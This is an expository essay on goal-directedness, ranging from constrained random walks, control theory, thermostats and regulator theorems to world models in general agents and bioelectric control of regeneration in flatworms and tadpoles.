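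A global constraint makes the parts of a process depend on one another. In the free random walk, each move is independent of the others. But if the walk must end at 10 and 300 of the first 500 moves go right, only 250 of the last 500 can. The early and late moves are therefore correlated, even though no early move acts on a later one. If a target constrains a throw in the same way, an early release should tend to occur with a compensating change elsewhere in the arm.

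Shaw and Kugler thought that force fields determine how a stone moves, while an animal also uses information from its surroundings. This information adds constraints that can change from moment to moment, but they did not think that goals override physics. A standard example in ecological psychology is a driver approaching a parked lorry. The angle the lorry takes up in her view, divided by the rate at which this angle grows, gives the time left before a collision at her present speed. If the lorry is 20 metres away and she is driving at 10 metres per second, the time left is 2 seconds, and she can get this without knowing the distance or the speed. The time left corresponds to T − t in the walk, and it is available in the light that reaches her eye now.

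CESPA describes experiments that change people's intention and measure the effect on their behaviour, such as having them steer a wheelchair through clutter either carefully or quickly. A model of only the chair, floor and obstacles would predict the same path in both cases. A causal model that included the instruction would predict a difference, however, so a difference in path is weak evidence for the constraint. The constraint adds something if it predicts which parts of the movement will compensate for one another.

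The theory also fits awkwardly into ecological psychology, the school it belongs to. According to *Intentions in ecological psychology*, intentions have not had a dominant role in ecological accounts of agency, apparently because many people assume that an intention is an internal representation. Ecological psychologists reject explanations by internal representations, so they need another account of how b gets into the equation.

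The philosopher Alicia Juarrero applies the idea of constraint to human action in general. She argues that an intention has to keep shaping a movement until it is finished, rather than just setting it off as one billiard ball moves another. A climber might want to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and be so unnerved by the thought that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the movement that would satisfy it, but he did not drop the man intentionally. The billiard-ball view has trouble explaining why, while Juarrero can say that his desire did not keep shaping the movement.

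She distinguishes two types of constraint. A context-free constraint changes the odds of each option separately, as when E is more common than Z in English. A context-sensitive constraint makes the odds of one thing depend on another, as when U becomes almost certain after Q. In her account, the parts of a brain constrain one another in this second way, and an intention is a pattern across the whole brain that changes which actions are likely. Someone who has decided to greet a friend across the street will probably wave or call out. They don't have to reject other movements one by one, because most drop out of consideration. If their right hand is full, they can wave with their left.

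Juarrero sees this as a way to revive Aristotle's final causes in a form that science can accept. The random walk shows exactly how an end can change the odds, which rose from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.625. But discarding the walks that missed changed the odds in the same way, so a change in the odds does not by itself show that a constraint is acting in the system.

Froese (2024), in *How mind and matter meet along the route to consciousness*, also requires that a goal make a difference to the system in its own right. If another account already explains what happens, there is no need to mention what is good for the system. A complete description of the brain, including how its parts constrain one another, would predict the wave as well as Juarrero's account does. She can answer that the organisation is the real cause and that a list of neurons leaves it out, but that is a claim about which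 explanation is better and does not lead to a different prediction about the hand.

### Predicting the present from the future

Even if an end condition adds no new cause, it can make prediction easier. McGregor and Chrisley (2020) argue this in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, using an imaginary scientist who has no concept of minds or purposes. She studies a blob, one centimetre across, on the floor below a rugged slope. A ball rolls down the slope and, always within 5 seconds, drops out of one of two chutes 10 centimetres apart. In more than 90 per cent of trials, the blob is under the correct chute by the time the ball drops out. The blob never exceeds a certain speed, and the scientist does not know what is inside it.

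She wants to predict which half of the floor the blob will be on after 3 seconds. Suppose the blob's top speed is 2 centimetres per second, and she has released the ball in a way that reliably sends it out on the left. The blob will probably be under the left chute at 5 seconds. If so, it can be at most 4 centimetres from the chute at 3 seconds, and it must be on the left half because the dividing line is 5 centimetres from the chute. McGregor and Chrisley call this reasoning temporal interpolation and liken it to a boundary value problem.

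In their appendix, McGregor and Chrisley calculate a lower limit on how reliable such a prediction is. Suppose half of the releases are of the kind that sends the ball left, and these work 99 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the blob finds the ball's chute in 90 per cent of trials, and that a blob that goes right cannot end up on the left. In 1,000 trials there are 500 "left" releases. After one of these, the blob can go right only if it misses the ball, which happens at most 100 times, or if the ball goes right, which happens about 5 times. The blob therefore goes left in at least 395 of the 500, or 79 per cent. McGregor and Chrisley get 78 per cent because they allow 10 trials for the ball going right.

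If the scientist knew the blob's mechanism, she could perhaps have reached the same conclusion by working forward. She could also have listed every release that leads the blob to the left, but the slope is so rugged that the list would look like arbitrary numbers. Saying that the blob ends up where the ball does is much shorter. If every ball released to the left also came out on the left, the forward description would be just as short, and referring to the end would have no advantage.

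The method also works for things without goals. McGregor and Chrisley describe a rock rolling down a slope with a line painted halfway down. An observer who sees nothing for the rock to catch on can predict that it will cross the line, because it will end up at the bottom. The blob and the marble in the bowl are also predictable from how they end up.

The two differ when something interferes with the ball. In a second experiment, the slope is inside a lead-lined box hung from cables in a vacuum. After the ball is released, a door closes, and then the scientist switches on a magnetic field that diverts the ball from chute 1 to chute 2. Judging only by where the ball will end up, she should expect the blob to move toward chute 2. But she also believes that no influence from inside the closed box can reach the blob. If she is right, the blob must move toward chute 1, as it would have without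 the magnet.

To predict this, she has to imagine a world unlike the actual one, where the magnet is off and the ball comes out of chute 1. McGregor and Chrisley argue that this imagined world plays the part of a belief and the meeting with the ball plays the part of a goal. The blob does what would achieve its goal if its belief were true, and here the belief is false. A well-known psychological test has the same structure. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a box, and another doll moves it while she is away. An observer who considered only goals would predict that Sally will go wherever the marble is now. To predict that she will go to the first box, the observer must also consider something like Sally's belief.

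Fallible beliefs enter the argument because causes are local. Without such beliefs, the assumption about the end would require the blob to respond to a magnet that cannot affect it. McGregor and Chrisley call the argument heuristic and do not claim that the blob really has beliefs. They also invented the results, so the thought experiment cannot show how often real systems behave like this. A real blob that behaved this way would be remarkable, because it would have to predict from the ball's first movements which chute the ball would leave by, despite the rugged slope.

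In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) look for evidence of goals in data. They use structural causal models, which are sets of equations that specify which variables directly affect which others. In their example, the weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room, but not each other. In the data, the heater is on whenever the weather is bad and off when it is good, and the room is always warm. Nothing in the causal model explains the match between weather and heater, but somebody turning the heater on when the room would otherwise be cold does explain it.

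One way to repair the model is to add a variable for this person's intention, which depends on the temperature and controls the heater. But the heater also affects the temperature, so the arrows form a loop. Giving each variable a date removes the loop but requires measurements at several times. Compagno and Zennaro instead avoid the loop by using two copies of the model, with the same weather in both. One copy represents what happened, and the other represents what would have happened if nobody had intervened. The heater in the first copy depends on the temperature in the second.

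The least-effort rule contains the same comparison. With u = 0 the system would stay at x, so b − x is the difference between the goal and where the system would end up without any action.

The method can also separate intended effects from side effects. Smoking gives a person pleasure and leaves tar in her lungs. If she would quit when smoking gave her no pleasure, but would continue even if it left no tar, then she smokes for the pleasure. The causal model alone cannot represent this difference, because smoking causes both effects.

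Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows how the causal system works, that it acts faster than the weather changes, and that no outside factor links the weather to the heater. Their argument depends heavily on the last assumption, because a timer that ran the heater all winter could produce a similar match without responding to the room's temperature. A thermostat would also produce the match, so no one could tell from the data whether the agent was a person.

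### Guidance from the surroundings

So far, the end condition has been either in the controller or in the observer's calculation. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock put the guidance outside the object. In their field theory, a goal-directed object moves within a larger physical structure, called a field, that directs it. The field must extend well beyond the object and stay stable for much longer than the object takes to move or change.

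McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, gives the example of a sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched. If a current carries the turtle off course, the Earth's magnetic field still surrounds it and indicates the way. McShea accepts that the turtle needs a complicated brain to use the field, but argues that the brain provides no information about where the turtle is or which way the beach lies. A collision between two billiard balls is not a field, because its effect is local.

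The turtle's guidance, like the torpedo's, seems to come from the future but comes from its present surroundings. The drift in the random walk also forms a field, with an arrow for every combination of position and time. But this field isn't stable, because the arrows get steeper as T approaches. Field theory is therefore better suited to goals that stay in place than to goals with a deadline.

McShea presents field theory as an empirical claim rather than a definition. He argues that all known goal-directed systems have this structure, but allows that others are possible in principle. For example, somebody could program a self-driving car with every turn before a journey, with no signals from outside. But the car could not correct errors, so the slightest one would ruin the trip. The theory therefore predicts that an object cut off from its field will lose its persistence. A reliable goal-directed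 system with no field would count against the theory.

The turtle also raises a difficulty, because the magnetic field alone cannot explain which way a turtle swims. As McShea describes it, a young turtle imprints on the magnetic pattern of its own beach. Two turtles from different beaches could therefore meet in the same water and the same field, and swim off in different directions. McShea does say that the effect of a field depends on the object. A neon restaurant sign draws hungry drivers to the restaurant and moths to the sign, and coyotes avoid both. But the more the direction depends on the animal, the less reason there is to say that only the field guides it.

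McShea says that field theory and cybernetics give the same account of how the torpedo works and differ only in emphasis, with field theory focusing on the sound around it and cybernetics on the electronics inside. In practice, field theory contributes a list of things to measure, including the strength of the field, how responsive the object is to it, and how reliably the object corrects its course. Like Cool and colleagues, McShea treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so he can accept the marble as a very simple case.

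McShea extends the idea to evolution. A bird called the white-throated rail reached the island of Aldabra from Madagascar and lost the ability to fly, probably because the island had no predators. The flightless birds died out when the sea covered the island. After it emerged again, birds of the same ancestral species recolonised it, and their descendants also became flightless. McShea treats the island's ecology as a field that directed the lineage to the same result twice. He responds to the objection that this only restates natural selection by saying that he wants a restatement, because it shows that selection has the same structure as other goal-directed processes. But the restatement gives no new prediction about the birds.

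A boundary can also act as a field. An atom in a helium balloon moves freely, but if somebody moves the balloon 10 feet north, the atom will on average end up 10 feet further north. The wall limits where the atom can be without determining its path.

### An instruction as a boundary condition

The neuroscientist Scott Kelso uses the term "boundary condition" for the instructions people receive in an experiment. *The motionable mind* (Kelso, 2025) returns to a task he introduced in the 1980s, in which people wag both index fingers in time with a metronome. The fingers can mirror each other (in-phase) or swing in parallel like windscreen wipers (anti-phase). As the metronome speeds up, people who start in anti-phase switch to in-phase, and they do not switch back when it slows down. People who start in-phase do not switch.

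The model that Kelso developed with Hermann Haken and Herbert Bunz describes this with one variable, φ, the difference between the two fingers' positions in their cycles. It is 0 in-phase and π in anti-phase:

dφ/dt = −m sin φ − 2n sin 2φ

Here m and n are positive, and n/m falls as the fingers move faster. Near anti-phase, a small deviation shrinks at a rate of 4n − m times its size, so the pattern is an attractor only while n is more than a quarter of m. With m = 1, lowering n from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces 4n − m from 1 to 0.2. If the random disturbances stay the same, this makes the variance of φ five times as large. The model therefore predicts that fluctuations grow and recovery slows before the switch, and experiments have found the growing fluctuations.

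Kelso draws attention to the experimenters' instruction not to intervene if the pattern began to change. Participants intended to let the pattern go, even though the switch looks spontaneous. People who try to hold the anti-phase pattern can keep it under conditions where it would otherwise switch. The instruction is a boundary condition in the sense that it comes from outside the equation, but unlike the condition on the random walk, it does not fix a state at a particular time.

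Kelso proposes that the size of the random term already in the model depends on what the person intends, and that people seem able to reduce their fluctuations intentionally. He prefers this to a more straightforward way of including the instruction, which is to add a term that strengthens the anti-phase attractor. He even suggests that intention is "hidden in the fluctuations". The random term has a fixed size in the standard model, so his proposal makes a prediction that the standard model does not.

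In *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026) tested this by having participants start in either the in-phase or the anti-phase pattern and try to hold on to it or let it go as a metronome rose from 1 to 3 beats a second. Trying to hold on to anti-phase delayed the switch, as Kelso expected. But beyond the speed at which people otherwise switched, it was associated with larger rather than smaller fluctuations.

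Some of the difference may come from the comparison, because the people who let go had by then moved to the steadier in-phase pattern. However, Dechaux and colleagues analysed an extended model and concluded that intention both stabilises the pattern and increases the fluctuations around it. A stronger attractor would have reduced the fluctuations if the random disturbances had stayed the same, so in this model the disturbances must have grown.

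The result supports Kelso's idea that an instruction can change the fluctuations, but not his suggestion about the direction of the change. It gives less support to his larger claim that the fluctuations come from "mental forces". The instruction came before the movements, and a causal model can include it as one more condition. Perhaps repeatedly correcting a pattern that is about to fail simply makes the fingers less steady.

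## Does a system have to store its goal?

When people wag their index fingers in time with a metronome, the in-phase pattern is stable even if nobody has asked for it, but to hold the anti-phase pattern at high speed, they have to remember an instruction. Similarly, some systems compare their present state with a stored value, while others reach an end state without any obvious record of it.

### Comparing the present with a stored value

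A car's cruise control clearly stores its goal. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, divides it into three parts. A sensor measures the car's speed, a comparator subtracts this from the desired speed, and an effector adjusts the throttle. Pressing the "set" button at 65 miles an hour gives the comparator a signal that stands for 65. If the car later reaches 70, the difference is −5 and the throttle closes a little.

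The goal a system stores can be much simpler than its behavior. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a heat-seeking missile whose goal is zero distance from a moving aircraft. That goal stays the same throughout the chase, although the missile's path changes constantly.

The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram made comparison the basic unit of behaviour in their 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. They called the unit TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. A carpenter hammering a nail tests whether its head is flush with the wood. If it sticks up, he hits it and tests again, and when it is flush he stops. Units can contain other units. Each blow, for example, involves lifting the hammer until it is high enough and then bringing it down. The exit distinguishes this loop from a thermostat's, which never finishes. It also gives a simple account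 of satisfied goals, because the carpenter can go on to the next nail.

Also in 1960, the physicist and engineer William Powers and two colleagues developed a related idea that became perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to control what they perceive. A driver who keeps the speedometer at 65 makes his travel time predictable but not his fuel consumption, which varies with hills and wind. He does not have to perceive the wind as long as he watches the speedometer.

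Powers argued that a living system's desired values come from inside it, whereas a cruise control gets its desired speed from the driver. For example, a driver asked to slow down may speed up to annoy his passenger. Powers arranged control systems in a hierarchy, where higher ones set the desired values of lower ones. Wanting to arrive by noon may lead a driver to aim for 65, which affects how far he wants to press the pedal. Most desired values in such a hierarchy are changing signals rather than permanent records. But the hierarchy has to end somewhere, and no higher system sets the values at the top.

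### A steam engine with no comparator

The centrifugal governor, which James Watt fitted to steam engines, keeps an engine's speed fairly steady without a comparator. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If the engine slows down, the arms drop and the linkage opens the valve.

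If the arms have length l and the spindle turns at Ω radians per second, they settle, ignoring friction, at an angle θ from the vertical where

cos θ = g/(lΩ²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute, 53 degrees at 70 and 62 degrees at 80. Below about 55 turns a minute the arms hang straight down.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary computer doing the same job. The computer would repeatedly measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. Each step would work on symbols that represented speeds and pressures. The governor has no such steps. Its arms and the engine's speed continuously affect each other. Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed, and thought their mutual influence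 was too subtle to be described as representation.

Van Gelder saw the governor as a better model for the mind than the digital computer. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he defended the general claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems and treated it as an open empirical hypothesis.

William Bechtel, another philosopher, replied that the angle does represent the speed. It carries information about how fast the engine is turning, and the valve mechanism uses that information to control the steam. The arms lag behind when the speed changes, which van Gelder could raise as an objection, but a thermometer also lags when somebody moves it into a warmer room, and we still say it shows the temperature. The two seem to disagree mainly about what counts as a representation, so a closer look at the engine would probably not settle it.

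*Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* objects that van Gelder leaves the relation between the governor and the mind ambiguous. Isaac thinks intuitions about such simple systems have had too much influence, and proposes a more complex comparison, the MONIAC, an analogue computer that works with flowing water.

Both sides of the dispute are looking at the wrong quantity to settle whether the governor stores its goal. The angle of the arms, if it represents anything, represents the engine's present speed. Even if Bechtel is right that it does, the governor might contain nothing that represents the speed it is supposed to keep.

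### Changing the goal and nothing else

A more direct way to look for a stored goal is to check whether changing one part of the system, and nothing else, can make it pursue a different end by the same means.

A thermostat passes this test. If somebody turns the dial from 20 to 18, the same sensor, valve and heater keep the room cooler. In the equation for the heated room, the temperature settles at (aO + bS)/(a + b), and small deviations shrink at the rate a + b. The set point S appears only in the first expression, so turning the dial changes where the temperature settles but not how fast it returns there. Cruise control also passes, as does the carpenter, who can leave the nail sticking out of the wood by a centimetre if he changes only his test for when to stop hammering.

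The governor also passes the test. Suppose the engine's load requires the valve to be half open, and the linkage half-opens it when the arms are at 53 degrees. The engine then settles at 70 turns a minute. If a mechanic adjusts the length of a rod so that the valve is half open at 62 degrees, the engine settles at 80. The arms, the valve and the steam work as they did before.

So a system can have an adjustable goal without comparing two signals. But the rod is a less clear-cut store of the goal than the dial, because it also transmits the correction to the valve, and nobody could read the target speed from its length without knowing the load and the rest of the mechanism.

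The system with two attractors, dx/dt = x − x³ + a, comes closer to failing because changing the bias a changes both the end and the means. When a goes from 0 to −0.3, the upper attractor moves from 1 to about 0.79, and small deviations from it shrink more slowly, at a rate of about 0.86 instead of 2.

A cup of coffee fails the test, because no change to the coffee or the cup alters the coffee's final temperature. A thicker cup only makes it cool more slowly. Heating the room would alter the final temperature, so the result depends on whether we count the room as part of the system. A marble in a bowl raises the same problem, since sliding the bowl changes where the marble comes to rest. The test can help find where a system stores its goal if it has one, but it can't show that the system has a goal.

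### What a stored goal has to do with memory

Pressing the "set" button on a car's cruise control takes a moment, but it affects the car for the rest of the journey. In this sense a stored goal is a memory, because it carries the effect of a past event into later behaviour. If somebody turns down a heating thermostat in July, an observer watching the house could not tell that its goal had changed until the weather got cold. Biologists have found something similar in flatworms, which can look normal but regrow a different body after being cut.

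However, a system can have a memory without a separate part to hold it. The system with two attractors stays near +1 or −1 until something pushes it over the boundary, so its state records which side the last large push left it on. But it can store only the end states that its dynamics already provide, whereas a thermostat's dial can be set to a temperature that the house has never had.

Friction holds the dial in position, and no second dial stores the correct position of the first. If every goal needed a separate record, that record would need one too, and so on without end. At some point, a system must stay in a state because of how it is built.

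### Does good control require a model?

A controller might need to store more than its goal. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that successful control requires a model of the system being controlled. They also thought poorly of control by error, which thermostats and cruise control use, because the error has to occur before the system can correct it. As an example of control that acts earlier, they described a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its blood gets warmer without cooling first because nerves in its skin detect the cold.

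The theorem they proved is narrower than their title. Let e be an event in the system, r the regulator's response and z the outcome, which depends on both. Each event has a fixed probability. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if it makes H as small as possible. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event, so that r = h(e) for some function h. They called this function a model.

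To prove this, suppose the regulator's responses to the same event sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could always reduce the entropy by choosing the more common outcome more often, so it was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any one event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and the simplest policy is to use the same response every time that event occurs.

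Some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense. A heating system that opens one of two identical valves at random controls the temperature as well as one that always opens the left valve. Conant and Ashby accepted such cases but called them unnecessarily complex.

The function h can also give the same output for every event. If the regulator alone determines the outcome, it can take the same action every time and still count as a model of a system it doesn't respond to. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success. A thermostat that always kept a bedroom at exactly 50 degrees would produce perfectly regular outcomes even if the owner wanted a different temperature.

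In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth points out that a regulator of this kind need not reconstruct the system's variables internally, which is what people usually mean by making a model. He offers a different theorem in which a limit on the information passing through the regulator can force it to build one. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* judges the original result correct but trivial. People still cite the original paper's title as though it were the theorem. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for instance, cites the theorem as showing that effective regulation requires an internal model, and says that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature. A thermostat measures room temperature, but that measurement doesn't predict how the temperature will change.

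A newer theorem covers every good regulator but uses a weaker idea of a model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), an observer chooses a set of acceptable states, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees. A regulator is good if, from some starting states, it and its environment stay within that set forever. An observer can interpret each internal state of a good regulator as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new input.

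The theorem applies to both a doorstop and a detective. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, and Virgo and colleagues do not recommend taking it seriously. A detective's beliefs change in complicated ways as she eliminates suspects. We therefore learn little from the fact that a regulator "has a model" until we know how much the model depends on what happens to the regulator.

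### The internal model principle

In 1976, the engineers Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham reached a firmer result for linear systems, known as the internal model principle. If a controller removes the error completely in the long run, even when the properties of the controlled system change slightly, it must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the dynamics that produce the disturbance.

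The heated room provides an example. With the outside temperature at 5 degrees and the dial at 20, it settled at 19.85. An engineer can remove the remaining error by adding a component that accumulates it over time:

dT/dt = −a(T − O) + b(S − T) + cI

dI/dt = S − T

As long as the room is too cold, I grows and the heater works harder. The system can settle only when T equals S exactly, and then I = a(S − O)/c. At 5 degrees outside, I settles at 15a/c, and at −5 degrees it settles at 25a/c. The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but its settled internal state corresponds to the outdoor temperature.

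Once the room is on target, I stays constant, as does the outside temperature, and in this sense the controller copies the disturbance. If the outside temperature instead falls by q degrees an hour, the copy is wrong, and the room stays aq/c degrees too cold. To cancel a daily rise and fall exactly, the controller would need a component that can oscillate with a 24-hour period.

In this example, the system models the weather, but its goal is still the temperature set on the dial. A system can therefore store a goal without modelling its surroundings, as an ordinary thermostat does, and a better model does not replace the stored goal.

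Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate a more abstract version of the principle, which Wonham proposed and later refined with a colleague, and set out its assumptions:

1. The environment affects the controlled system, but neither that system nor the controller affects the environment. The controller can observe the whole state of the system it controls.
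2. From any starting point, everything eventually reaches the target states and remains there.
3. Once on target, the controller changes in a way that no longer depends on the controlled system.
4. After everything has settled, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole.

It follows that every settled state of the environment has a matching state in the controller, and the match holds as time passes. If ν gives the controller state that matches an environment state e, then

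ν(next state of e) = next state of ν(e)

In the heated room, ν is the formula I = a(S − O)/c.

Baltieri and colleagues consider the third assumption strong, because a controller in a noisy world usually has to keep reacting even near its target. They find the fourth hard to justify in practice. Without it, the controller still models the whole system, including itself.

Baltieri and colleagues then connect this kind of model to Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer updates beliefs as evidence arrives. For any state of the controller, they treat the set of all environment states that match it as a belief. In the heated room, each value of I matches a single outdoor temperature. A cruder controller might have one state for all outdoor temperatures between 4 and 6 degrees, which an observer could interpret as a belief that the temperature is in that range. They prove that such beliefs update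 consistently.

However, this is a very limited kind of Bayesian reasoning. The beliefs are lists of possibilities without probabilities, and new observations don't change them. The controller stays in step with its environment without observing it, much as an accurate clock stays in step with the sun.

### Agents with many goals

These theorems concern one regulation task at a time. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can pursue many different goals, and its result does involve prediction. It shows that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its choices contain an approximate model of its environment. This model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state.

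In their proof, the agent chooses between pairs of goals. Suppose that a lift button works 70 per cent of the time and the agent will press it ten times. Its first action commits it to one of two goals: that the button works at most r times, or that it works more than r times. The second goal is more likely to succeed when r is 6 (65 per cent), and the first when r is 7 (62 per cent). An agent that always chooses the better goal therefore switches at 7, and anyone who watches it switch can estimate that the button works about seven times in ten. Repeating this for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment.

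The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely and whose probabilities never change. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. It always takes the same action when it has the same history and the same goal. It must also succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, for all goals with up to n steps in sequence. Then the error in the estimate of P is at most

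√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose an agent does only half as well as the best possible one, so δ is 0.5. If P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 101 steps and 0.01 for goals of 10,001 steps. The error can be larger relative to P when an event is rare. If P is 0.01, the bound for 101 steps is about 0.02, twice P, so the agent might know almost nothing about that event.

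The theorem depends on goals having more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. This is one reason the theorem does not apply to thermostats. A thermostat's dial offers many goals, but each is a single temperature to reach rather than a sequence of steps.

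To see what happens when the assumptions fail, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The models the researchers recovered were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by extending the result to agents that choose at random and to environments that are only partly observable. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

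The agent in these theorems receives its goal as a separate input, so it passes the alteration test by definition. If somebody changes the goal, the same agent pursues a different end. The theorems therefore cannot show that a system needs a separate goal, because they assume it has one.

They also don't show where the model came from, although Richens and colleagues say that the agent "must have learned" it. The proof depends only on the agent's choices, so it would still apply if a programmer had written every response by hand. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent whose choices contain a model may not use it to plan, so the proof also leaves open whether the agent compares predicted futures.

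## How do bodies regrow toward a target shape?

A salamander can regrow a leg, but nobody has found anything in its body that shows the target shape the way a thermostat's dial shows the target temperature. Biologists therefore have to work out from experiments whether its tissues store the shape of a leg at all.

Michael Levin, whose laboratory at Tufts University has done many of these experiments, thinks that growth and repair are goal-directed in much the same sense as a heating system. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) applies William James's definition of intelligence, "the ability to reach the same goal by different means", to groups of cells. In his account, their goal is the target morphology, the shape at which growth and repair stop.

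Levin describes growth as movement through morphospace, the space of possible body shapes. Each coordinate is a measurement, such as the length of a head or the distance between the eyes, so a body is one point and its growth is a path. Unlike state space, morphospace leaves out the voltages, chemicals and gene activity inside the body. Two animals at the same point in morphospace can therefore grow differently after an injury, as some flatworms do.

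### Limbs, kidneys and faces

A salamander's leg regrows correctly wherever it is cut. The animal replaces only the hand after a cut at the wrist, and almost the whole limb after a cut near the shoulder.

The fact that a limb regrows only its missing part is weaker evidence for a stored picture of the limb than it seems. Suppose each cell carried a number, from 1 at the shoulder to 10 at the fingertips, and the cells at a wound kept producing the next number until they reached 10. A cut at 7 would produce 8, 9 and 10, and a cut at 3 would produce 4 through 10. The limb would regrow correctly every time, even though each cell held information only about its own position.

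Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, mention a result that is harder to explain with such a rule. A tail transplanted to where an amphibian's limb belongs slowly turns into a limb. A complete tail has no missing numbers to fill in, so the signal to change presumably comes from the rest of the body.

Bodies can also build a similar shape from cells of a different size. In the 1940s the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts with extra sets of chromosomes, which make the cells larger. Their kidney tubules stayed about the usual width, with fewer cells around each tube. Where the cells were largest, a single cell bent round to enclose the channel. Bending one cell is a different process from lining up several, yet it produced about the same shape. This doesn't show that the newt stores the width of a tubule, since mechanical forces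 might fix it.

Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, measured how tadpoles repair their faces. They interfered with a proton pump in frog embryos, which altered the cells' voltage and acidity and produced a wide range of facial defects. They followed the tadpoles as they grew, using a method that compares shapes after removing differences in size, position and rotation. Over the first few months, before the tadpoles turned into frogs, misshapen jaws and gill arches grew much closer to normal, but other defects remained.

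The displaced parts also moved in directions that differed significantly from their normal movements. If they had followed a fixed programme of movements from the wrong starting places, the jaw would have ended up in the wrong place. However, the faces of untreated tadpoles also become more alike before metamorphosis, so part of the convergence is ordinary development.

Vandenberg and colleagues suggested that facial structures measure and adjust their position relative to nearby organs. If they are right, the target could be a set of distances between neighbouring structures, and no part of the tadpole would need a map of the whole face.

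### Flatworms that grow a second head

When a planarian flatworm is cut across the middle, the front half grows a tail at the wound and the back half grows a head, even though the cells on either side of the cut were neighbours a moment earlier. Durant, Lobo and colleagues conclude in *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (2016) that cells at the wound need information from the rest of the fragment to make the right end.

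Some of this information may travel through gap junctions, channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut the heads and tails off worms from a single clone. Within half an hour, they put the trunks in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, and kept them there for three days. They then moved the worms to plain spring water and counted heads on day 21. Normally a trunk regrows one head and one tail. Of nearly 600 treated trunks, 25 per cent grew a head at each end, 72 per cent looked normal and about 3 per cent became shapeless worms without eyes.

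Octanol washes out of the tissue within about a day. But when Durant and colleagues cut both heads off 100 two-headed worms and left the trunks in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. They could repeat this over months, until the worms were too small to cut. Octanol does not cause mutations, and suppressing three gap-junction proteins with RNA interference also produces two-headed worms, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to octanol.

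When Durant and colleagues recut 155 of the normal-looking worms in plain water, 23 per cent, or about 36, grew two heads. They had at first assumed that octanol had not affected these worms. Further rounds of cutting gave roughly the same ratio. If a quarter of the normal-looking worms become two-headed at each cut, 75 per cent still look normal after one cut, 56 per cent after two and 24 per cent after five. Two-headed worms do not turn back without further treatment, so repeated cutting would eventually make nearly all the worms two-headed.

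Durant and colleagues call these normal-looking worms cryptic. The pattern of voltage across their bodies differed from that in untreated worms, but the researchers found no difference in tissue structure, the activity of key genes for head and tail, or the distribution of stem cells. They measured the voltage pattern with a fluorescent dye, which shows only the outermost few layers of cells, to a depth of about 50 micrometres.

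The voltage difference might be a by-product of some other change. Gap junctions carry small molecules as well as electric current, so the octanol result alone could not show that voltage was responsible. Durant and colleagues therefore cut two-headed worms and soaked them in SCH-28080, a drug that alters voltage by blocking an ion pump rather than gap junctions. This treatment could restore one-headed regrowth, while worms that received only the solvent remained two-headed. However, a pump blocker can have chemical effects of its own.

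Octanol can also reverse an early step toward forming a tail. In another experiment, Durant and colleagues left cut trunks in water for two days. By then, a gene that marks tails was active at the rear of all ten worms examined. They then applied octanol for three days. By day 5, the marker had disappeared in three of ten worms and faded in three more, while untreated worms still had it.

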